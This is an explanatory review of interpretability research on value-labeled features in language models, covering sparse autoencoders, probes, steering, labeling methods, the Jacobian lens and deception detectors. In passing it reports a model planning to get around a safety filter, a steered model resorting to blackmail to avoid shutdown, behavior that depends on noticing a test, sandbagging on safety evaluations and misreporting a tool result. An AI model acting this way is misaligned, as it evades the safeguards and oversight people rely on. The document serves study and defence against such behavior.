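# Concept-mentioning features and behavior-driving features in language models

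## What is a value-labeled feature, and what might it be tracking?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers and compute with them to produce more text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, look for patterns in the numbers that correspond to something a person can recognize. They call such a pattern a feature and name it in ordinary words. Some features respond to a famous bridge or to errors in computer code. A value-labeled feature is one named after a value, virtue or vice, such as honesty, deception or sycophancy (flattery and too-ready agreement). These features attract attention because their names suggest they could reveal things about a model's character that its answers alone might not.

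A feature's label can mislead. Suppose a company trains a language model to be a helpful and truthful assistant, and finds that a feature labeled "honesty" is less active afterwards. One researcher takes this as a warning that training has weakened whatever made the model honest. Another finds it reassuring, because they think that the feature responds to talk about honesty and that the trained model now gives straight answers without dwelling on the subject. Both readings fit the measurement. To choose between them, the researchers need to know what activates the feature and what it does once active, and they can't learn either from the label.

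### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token. Below, "activation" means the vector at one token and one layer.

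A list of numbers is also a point in a space with that many dimensions, which is why researchers speak of directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, builds on the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions. If a model has a direction for honesty, the distance an activation extends along it measures how strongly that concept is present. A companion hypothesis, superposition, holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Templeton and colleagues find these ideas useful and fairly persuasive, but they concede that researchers have not tested them much.

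### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of these directions in advance. To find them, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is for an activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

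Here $e_i$ is a learned vector and $b_i$ a learned number. The product $e_i \cdot x$ measures how well the activation lines up with $e_i$, $b_i$ acts as a threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature is therefore either off or on to some positive degree. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each of the $F$ features has its own direction $d_i$. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset plus the directions of all active features, each scaled by how active that feature is. Training reduces both the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total activity of the features. Penalizing activity makes the result sparse, meaning that few features are active at once. The largest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, but in all three, fewer than 300 features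 were active on an average token.

The dictionary is an approximation and has gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Failing to find an "honesty" feature would therefore be poor evidence that a model doesn't represent honesty.

The two equations also show why a label can be wrong. The vector $e_i$ determines when a feature turns on, and $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the activation. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which are evidence about $e_i$. The effect of $d_i$ on the model's answer depends on the later layers, which may use that direction heavily or not at all. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what SAEs are good for, defines a feature as a number that the network computes and a concept as a characteristic that people describe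 in natural language. Under these definitions, a label is a hypothesis that a feature matches a concept.

### Probes, steering and ablation

To build a probe, researchers start with a concept. They collect examples with and without some property, such as truthful and deceptive replies, record the model's activations on each, and train a simple classifier to separate the two sets. A linear probe also yields a direction, so *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A probe has the advantage of a definite target, but it will use any difference between the two sets of examples to separate them. If the deceptive replies all concern crime, a probe that only detects crime will score well.

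SAEs have no clear advantage as detectors of concepts that researchers can specify beforehand, such as honesty. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the original activations. They think the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

Probes and SAE readings show only that an internal pattern and a property occur together. To find out what a feature does, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering means adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the activation, or fixing $f_i$ at a chosen level (clamping), and observing how the output changes. Ablation means removing the feature's contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, from the activation to see which behavior depended on it.

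Interventions and activity readings can pick out quite different features. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ranked features by the effect of removing them. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal mattered most. The feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, ranked 70th by activity. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the proportion is not a general estimate, but it shows that a strongly active feature may have little effect on the answer.

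### What alignment training changes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document. Alignment training follows and is meant to shape how the model behaves. Developers may train the model on written examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), on people's or other models' judgments of which of two replies is better (preference data), or by trial and error against a score (reinforcement learning). These methods all adjust the model's weights, so they can change when a feature turns on and how later layers respond to it. They also change the text the model writes, which matters because a feature's average activity depends on the text researchers average over.

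### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quotation does both in the sentence "'Aristotle' refers to Aristotle," where the first "Aristotle" refers to the name and the second to the man. The entry also cites Donald Davidson's 1979 recollection that logic students used to hear a "stern sermon" about confusing the two.

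People who read feature labels can similarly confuse mention with enactment. A text mentions a value when it discusses it, as in a passage about lying. The model enacts the value when its own conduct fits the concept, as when it lies, even if the text contains no word for lying.

The analogy is loose, because the philosophers' distinction concerns words and this one concerns subject matter and conduct. A philosopher would say that "The salesman lied about the mileage" uses the word "lied" and doesn't mention it. Here the sentence counts as mention, because lying is only a subject for the model that reads it. Lying itself counts as use here, even though a liar doesn't use the word "lie" by lying.

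Mention and enactment can also occur together. *Uses of Mention*, a 1999 Harvard dissertation, makes a similar argument about words, that speakers often use and mention an expression at the same time. If a model has run no tests but writes "To be honest, I ran all the tests," it mentions honesty while being dishonest. A feature that is active on that sentence might be responding to the mention or to the dishonesty.

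### Four roles a feature can have

Combining the two distinctions, subject against conduct and what turns a feature on against what it does, gives four possible roles. Here they are for a feature labeled "honesty":

| Role | What it would look like for honesty | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention-detecting | Active on an essay about truthfulness or a proverb about liars | More activity on texts about honesty than on texts about other subjects |
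| Word-producing | When raised, makes the model bring up honesty or write "to be honest" | Steering changes the vocabulary of the replies |
| Enactment-detecting | Active when the model, or a character in a story, owns up to a mistake, though no word for honesty appears | Activity differs between honest and dishonest replies on the same subject |
| Behavior-driving | When raised, makes the model admit a mistake it would otherwise have hidden | Steering or ablation changes how truthful the replies are |

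Researchers can study whether a feature is mention-detecting or enactment-detecting by reading activations alone, because these terms describe what turns the feature on. To establish that a feature is word-producing or behavior-driving, they have to intervene on it, because those terms describe what it does.

A single feature could have several roles. If a feature both detected mentions of honesty and drove honest behavior, a lecture about honesty in the user's message could make the model's reply more truthful. Word-producing features are also easier to distinguish from behavior-driving ones for some values than for others. A model can talk about honesty at length while saying false things, but a model that gushes over a user's mediocre poem is already being sycophantic.

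The researcher who treated the drop in the "honesty" feature as a warning took the feature to be behavior-driving, while the colleague took it to be mention-detecting.

Real models contain features that play one role without the other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction $d_i$ most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on that list. For the output score, they raised the feature while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely a token from the list became. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary" and scored 0.82 on input and almost zero on output.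 Raising it very high only made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in a late layer scored zero on input, yet raising it by the right amount produced fluent sentences about hair.

These scores are based on tokens, so they can be used to test whether a feature detects mentions of a concept or produces words related to it, but not whether it affects the model's conduct. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. This complicates the study of values, because the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and at least one SAE that Anthropic has since used in safety work take their activations from a middle layer.

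Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, gives evidence that some features detect enactment. A safety filter had stopped an early version of the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged the block and then wrote a plan for getting around it. As it wrote the plan, features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, although the text mentioned none of these. Output from another tool, which translates activations into sentences, suggested that the model was treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a judgment that doing so was wrong.

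A feature can also activate when nobody is doing what its label names. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a "fraud/deception" feature that activated when users asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-center trainees. Anthropic could not tell whether the model was checking the roleplay for deception or representing the roleplay as deceptive.

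Features that produce words are harder to separate from features that drive behavior, since both change the output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses to do so. Two of the features looked alike when described in the usual way, by the texts that activate them and the tokens they favor, but raising one led the model to blackmail and raising the other did not. The feature that led to blackmail fed into later features about acting on a willingness to act, while the other fed into features about describing that willingness. The result rests on a single scenario, and the team asks readers to treat it like preliminary work presented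 at a lab meeting.

### The 2024 dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet

Much of the interest in value-labeled features goes back to the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues published in May 2024. Earlier work on SAEs had mostly dealt with small models. These dictionaries came from a commercial model and included features for sycophantic praise, secrecy, treacherous turns, manipulation, and openness and honesty.

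The team used two standards for a label. The concept should reliably be present in the text when the feature is active, and changing the feature should change behavior in a matching way. The texts that most strongly activated the sycophantic praise feature included a toast to the Emperor Nero. The team also tested several value-labeled features against the second standard. When they clamped the sycophantic praise feature to five times its highest observed activity, Claude lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". When they clamped the secrecy feature to the same multiple, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

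In a small case study, researchers asked a model to forget a word, which a model of this kind cannot do while the word is still in the conversation. By default, the model claimed to have forgotten it. When they clamped the openness and honesty feature to a high value, the model answered accurately. When they clamped a feature for internal conflict and dilemmas instead, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The honesty feature could therefore make the model truthful, at least on this prompt, but the experiment doesn't show whether the feature's ordinary, much lower activity determines how truthful the model usually is. Because a feature with a quite different label also produced an honest answer, it is risky to treat the one labeled "honesty" as the sole source of the model's honesty.

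Templeton and colleagues warned that "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world" are different things. Human writing contains many stories of betrayal and flattery, so they thought it unsurprising that a model trained on a broad sample of it should have features for both. They were more interested in when such features activate than in the fact that they exist.

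The researchers found that when people asked Claude about itself, features related to destructive AI, consciousness and emotions became active. These activations don't necessarily reveal hidden motives. They point out that a model could use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its training is meant to make it harmless, and features for emotions while telling the user that it has none.

A common assumption in the field can lead to this mistake. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the theory behind SAEs, observes that much work in practice treats each dictionary unit as standing for a simple "feature of the input". Someone who assumes this will describe a feature by the text that activates it, and may never consider the other roles.

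### Internal measurements in safety audits

In 2024 these were research questions, but laboratories have since begun using internal measurements to assess new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment, which tests for unwanted behavior.

Intervening on a direction inside a model can change an audit's findings. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. If they had only observed that the direction was active, they could not have told how much the 0% rate depended on it.

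Comparing a model before and after training is harder. In the Claude Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic had trouble explaining changes in misaligned behavior by changes in the model's features. The causal effects of individual features often changed during training, and there was no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behavior and the change in its activity. If a feature's effect can change while its label stays the same, its activity before training may not mean the same thing as its activity afterward.

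## Where do feature labels come from, and what do they leave out?

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has far too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels, usually from the text that activates each feature.

### Describing a feature by the text that activates it

To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large collection of text, record the feature's activity at every token, and rank the passages by the feature's highest activity in each. They give the top passages, often with a few weaker ones, to a second language model, called the explainer, and ask what the passages have in common. Its answer, usually a phrase or sentence, becomes the label.

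Researchers then score the label. In simulation scoring, another model reads the label and a passage, without seeing the feature's recorded activations, and guesses how active the feature is at each token. The more closely the guesses track the recorded activations, the higher the score. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, trace the pipeline to 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. A neuron is a single unit in one of a model's layers, and researchers can label it the same way they label an SAE feature.

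Other scoring methods use the label to generate test sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature, according to its label, and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the feature's peak activity is higher, on average, for the sentences that should activate it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies several scoring methods, including simulation and the synthesis of new inputs, to neuron descriptions written by AI agents.

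Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, shows two automated labels for a feature in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. One, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, is "John". The other, from OpenAI's o4-mini, is a sentence about the name John and close variants such as Johnson in lists of proper names. The labels roughly agree, but a reader can't tell from either one whether the feature makes the model write "John".

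A high score for a label doesn't show that the feature affects the model's behavior, because these tests all measure how well the label predicts the feature's activity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that neurons from the original GPT-2 project lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

### Why rare conduct drops out of a label

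A label can be badly incomplete even as a description of what activates a feature. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly when a text discusses lying and when the model itself lies. Suppose also that the researchers' collection mixes web pages with chatbot transcripts, and that one passage in 1,000 discusses lying while one in 50,000 contains a lie by the model.

In 10 million passages there are then 10,000 mentions and 200 enactments. Enactments make up 200 of the 10,200 passages that activate the feature, or just under 2%. If the top 20 are in effect a random draw from these, the expected number of enactments among them is

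$$20 \times \frac{200}{10{,}200} \approx 0.4$$

About two times in three, the explainer's examples would include no cases of the model itself lying. It would reasonably label the feature "discussions of lying", although the feature responds just as strongly when the model lies.

The scoring step would probably not catch the omission. If the test passages come from the same collection, about 98% of those that activate the feature discuss lying, so the label predicts the feature's activity very well. Testing on newly generated sentences has the same problem, because a model given the label "discussions of lying" will write discussions of lying. The feature will activate on them, and the label will pass even though the test included no actual lies.

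The example assumes that the feature fires equally strongly on lies and on discussions of lying. If it fired slightly more strongly on every lie than on any discussion, the 200 lies would fill all 20 places and the label would leave out the discussions. A list of top passages can therefore hide all the triggers of either kind. For features related to values, the list is more likely to show passages that mention the concept, because people often write about honesty and deceit, and a collection made only of web pages contains none of the model's own conduct.

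An explainer may also fail to recognize a lie in the passages it is given. "I ran all the tests" is a lie if the model ran none, but the sentence alone doesn't show whether it did. Unless the passage includes that evidence, a lie among the top 20 looks like an ordinary remark about software, and the explainer may treat it as noise. A discussion of lying is easier to recognize because it contains the word.

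The choice of text matters for all of these methods. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues come from. The post calls for tests on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), gibberish and system prompts, arguing that a description is most useful if it holds in situations nobody has examined yet. It offers no experiments, but the rarity calculation supports its concern. Adding more passages of the same kind would leave the 50-to-1 ratio unchanged, but using a set of transcripts in which researchers already know whether the model lied would change it.

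### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's scores, which appeared in the previous section, put numbers on the gap between what activates a feature and what it promotes. Both begin with the logit lens, a quick way to read a direction as words. A model ends its computation by normalizing the last layer's vector and multiplying it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same operation to a feature's direction $d_i$, as though $d_i$ were the final vector:

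$$\ell(d_i) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

The 20 tokens with the highest scores form the list, $L$, that both scores use. For the input score, Arad and colleagues take the most active token from each of 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on "In my experience," once normally and once with the feature raised by ten times the activity of the strongest feature present. In each run they find the token from $L$ that the model ranks highest, and combine its place in the ranking, $r$, with its probability, $p$:

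$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, which is about 256,000 tokens for Gemma 2. The factor in brackets is therefore close to 1 for any token near the top, and the output score is nearly the same as a probability. The late-layer "hair" feature scored 0.81, so when Arad and colleagues raised it, the model gave roughly 81% probability to one of the hair-related tokens as the next word after "In my experience,".

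The sample included 2,600 features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 4,200 from the 9-billion-parameter version. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern reversed. This fits the layers' roles, since early layers process the text the model has just read and the last ones prepare the next token. So a label based on activating text is least informative about a feature's effect in the last layers, where the effect on words is strongest.

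A few features scored high on both but had odd effects. One in layer 18 of the smaller model responded to "contact", and raising it made the model write about "the lenses of the lenses", because it promoted "lenses", a word that often follows "contact". Arad and colleagues found this pattern across features with high input scores, and suggest that features scoring high on both may be less suitable for steering.

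Because these scores are based on tokens, they can miss a feature that affects behavior. A feature that makes a model admit its mistakes might raise the probability of "Actually" in one conversation and of "I" or "sorry" in another, but after "In my experience," the model has no mistake to admit. The feature's output score could therefore be close to zero, while a feature that makes the model write "honestly" at every opportunity could score close to one. A researcher who kept only features with high output scores would keep the "honestly" feature and might throw away the one that makes the model admit mistakes. The score is well designed for what Arad and colleagues wanted, which was to find features that bring a chosen concept into the text.

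### What AxBench rewards

The scores also bear on a dispute about whether SAEs are useful for steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares ways of steering a model toward a concept. Researchers steer the model while it responds to an ordinary instruction, and a judge model rates the reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are whether it includes the concept, is fluent, and follows the instruction. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall rating zero.

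SAE features did poorly in the original results. Arad and colleagues suspected that the benchmark had used the wrong features, and repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model to include the concept) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
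| ReFT-r1 (a steering method that learns from examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selecting features by their output helps, but by less than the two- to threefold gain Arad and colleagues describe. That figure is roughly right when compared with the published SAE scores. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The rerun had already scored higher than the published results before any filtering, which they think may be due to a different sample of instructions or instability in the judge.

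Alternatively, the features may have been fine but badly labeled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced automated labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on their own posts in Stack Exchange forums. They measured the share of tokens in each post on which a feature was active, and matched the feature to the tag that this share predicted best. They also required a minimum output score. Features labeled this way steered about as well as the LoRA baseline for several forums, though less well than prompting. Dropping the output-score requirement reduced performance only modestly.

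A careful label based on input can predict a feature's effect quite well, at least for topics. This is evidence against the strongest conclusion one might draw from Arad and colleagues, that the text that activates a feature reveals almost nothing about its effects. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised by the result, since a correlation needn't reflect a cause.

A concept in *AxBench* names what a text is about, as a forum tag does for a post. One of the benchmark's prompts asks a model for a response that "incorporates elements related to" the concept. Suppose the concept is honesty and the instruction is to report on a piece of work. A reply that praises honesty while hiding a failure would meet this request, but one that admits the failure without mentioning honesty might not. A high *AxBench* score therefore shows that a feature can make a model write about a subject, but not that it changes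 the model's conduct.

### Labels that start from the output

If labels based on activating text leave out a feature's effects, one remedy is to write labels from those effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. VocabProj, which uses less compute, only inspects the model's weights. It applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and gives the explainer the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange intervenes on the model by clamping the feature to a high value on 32 short random texts, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most on average.

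They also devised a test of whether a label matches a feature's effect. The model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" to produce three sets of texts, one with the feature raised and two with other, randomly chosen features raised. A judge model reads the label and picks the set that fits it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

For SAE features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating text and 56.5% of the time with VocabProj labels. Labels based on activating text were better at predicting what activates a feature. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj labels. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy, but they ran it on thousands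 of features in four models and the pattern was consistent.

A good example is a feature that activates on text about business and competition. Increasing its activation makes the model write about war. Neither observation explains the feature well alone, but together they suggest that it is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", and that it promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings.

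To see how often input and output labels differ, they compared the two by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. In 41 cases the labels were similar. In 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the trade-war case, and in another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. In the remaining 13 the labels had no clear relation. So even among labels that passed both tests, the input label alone was incomplete or misleading in 59 of the 100 cases.

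Output labels can also reveal gaps in the text collection. Researchers call a feature "dead" if nothing in their collection activates it, and up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 dictionaries were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for 1,850 of these features, based on the words each one promotes. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in residual-stream dictionaries, but only 9% of those in dictionaries for the MLP layers, the parts of the model that contain its neurons. Many of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one word. Since a large collection can lack even a single unusual token, it can also lack examples of a particular kind of misconduct.

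Some researchers now label neurons by their output too. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so its contributions all lie along a single line. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pushes the model toward "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. This effect is quite simple, but an explainer given passages about password cracking and the New Testament has little chance of finding the connection, and the neuron's automated description doesn't include the name.

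Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are thought to be uninterpretable in large part because researchers look only at what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) go further and analyze neurons without running the model on any text. They noticed that when a neuron encodes one coherent concept, its projection onto the vocabulary has high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens score far from the rest. Their method searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that reveal directions with this property.

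Output labels can describe only what single tokens can express, and a list of tokens may fit more than one kind of effect. Even labels that combined both kinds of evidence would not have distinguished between the two desperation features that Goel and colleagues studied, only one of which led Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the final layer. This often yields nonsense in early and middle layers, because later layers can re-encode information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this re-encoding with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how the later layers would transform the activation.

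A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Suppose researchers nudge one number in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Every number in the final-layer vectors at that token and at later tokens may shift slightly in response, and the Jacobian records by how much. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

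The average runs over the token where the nudge occurs, over that token and all later ones where its effect could appear, and over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text. The result is one matrix for each layer. To read an activation, Gurnee and colleagues multiply it by this matrix and then convert the result into token probabilities in the usual way:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

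The top-ranked tokens are the ones this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses the concept in that prompt. For example, if a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" if a statement is honest and "no" otherwise, a nudge toward "honest" would make "yes" more likely. This effect is specific to that prompt, so it mostly disappears in an average over a thousand others, while any general tendency to say "honest" remains.

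J-lens readings can include words that appear nowhere in the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but at intermediate layers the lens showed "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done" as the count went on. In a model organism disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These words seem to fit what the model was doing rather than the subject of its text, so the J-lens can pick up signs of enactment that a keyword search would miss. Researchers can apply it to a feature's direction or a neuron's output vector as well as to a whole activation. Shone and Dunlap use it to interpret the neurons they study.

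The J-lens still describes each direction by the words it makes the model more likely to say. If a direction changes behavior without making any particular word more likely across ordinary contexts, the lens can't label it well. Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's features lie outside the space that the lens captures. The basic version also covers only single-token concepts. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next word. The Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, so it may not predict what happens when researchers push a feature to several times its normal maximum.

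Some of the noise is avoidable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey, in the October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original method weights all token positions equally, so positions with very noisy gradients corrupt the average. They sort activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster and learn a weight for each, which in practice mostly discards the bad clusters. Their J++ lens more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a public review written at Anthropic's request, is enthusiastic about the research but predicts that the J-lens will be useful only in limited ways in practice, such as generating hypotheses during an audit.

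### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words is a limited way to describe what a model is computing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce several sentences instead. These autoencoders work on a whole activation at one token, so they describe the combined effect of many features rather than giving each feature a fixed label.

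The method uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, takes an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. A description succeeds if it carries enough information to recover the numbers. This is a stricter demand than predicting when one feature is active, and it doesn't depend on a list of top passages.

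When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so they first trained it on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text up to the token in question. After this step, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning then raised this to between 60% and 80%. The starting point may matter for values. A summary mainly describes a text's subject, so the verbalizer starts out describing what the text mentions, and learns to describe behavior only as far as doing so helps the reconstructor.

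Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The descriptions often contained false claims about the text, such as a reference to a specific historical source that the passage never cited. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text, but they had no equivalent reference for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

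However, they could intervene on the model's activations. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at a single token. This made odd answers more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" appeared in the answer, so the edit changed the model's choice without simply making it more likely to say "penalty". This was a toy setting, but token-based scores can't provide this kind of evidence.

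Value-laden words can also appear in the descriptions during ordinary work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model misreported the result, but not at the tokens leading up to it. The researchers concluded that the model had detected the mismatch and had not been planning to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's SAE features supported part of this account: the model had computed the answer before calling the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's output.

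## Do deception detectors respond to deceiving or to the subject of deception?

Researchers have tested deception inside language models more thoroughly than any other value concept. Deception suits such tests because researchers can often check a lie against, for example, a tool log, the rules of a game or the model's own earlier answer. What a detector responds to also matters in practice, because one that goes off whenever a conversation turns to lying can't be used to monitor a model that writes fiction, explains fraud or plays games.

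### A probe trained on two instructions

Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained their main probe on pairs of examples. In one example of each pair, they told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a deceptive person. They then added the same factual statement to both, as though the model had written it.

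They discard the last five tokens of each statement. After "The blue whale is the", the model could still go on to say something true or something false, so the probe can't learn from how the sentence ends. They then fit a logistic regression to the activation $x$ at each remaining token:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is the learned direction, $b$ is a learned number, and $p(x)$ estimates the probability that the activation came from the deceptive half of a pair. The score for a whole reply is an average over its tokens.

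The model never lies in these training examples. The two halves differ in essentially one word, "honest" or "deceptive". The probe might therefore learn to detect that the model is prepared to deceive, or that someone has mentioned deceptive people. Either signal would separate the training examples perfectly, so only the tests can show which one the probe learned.

The probe's tests included a simulated trader that conceals its use of insider information and a model that deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Its AUROC on such scenarios was above 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones.

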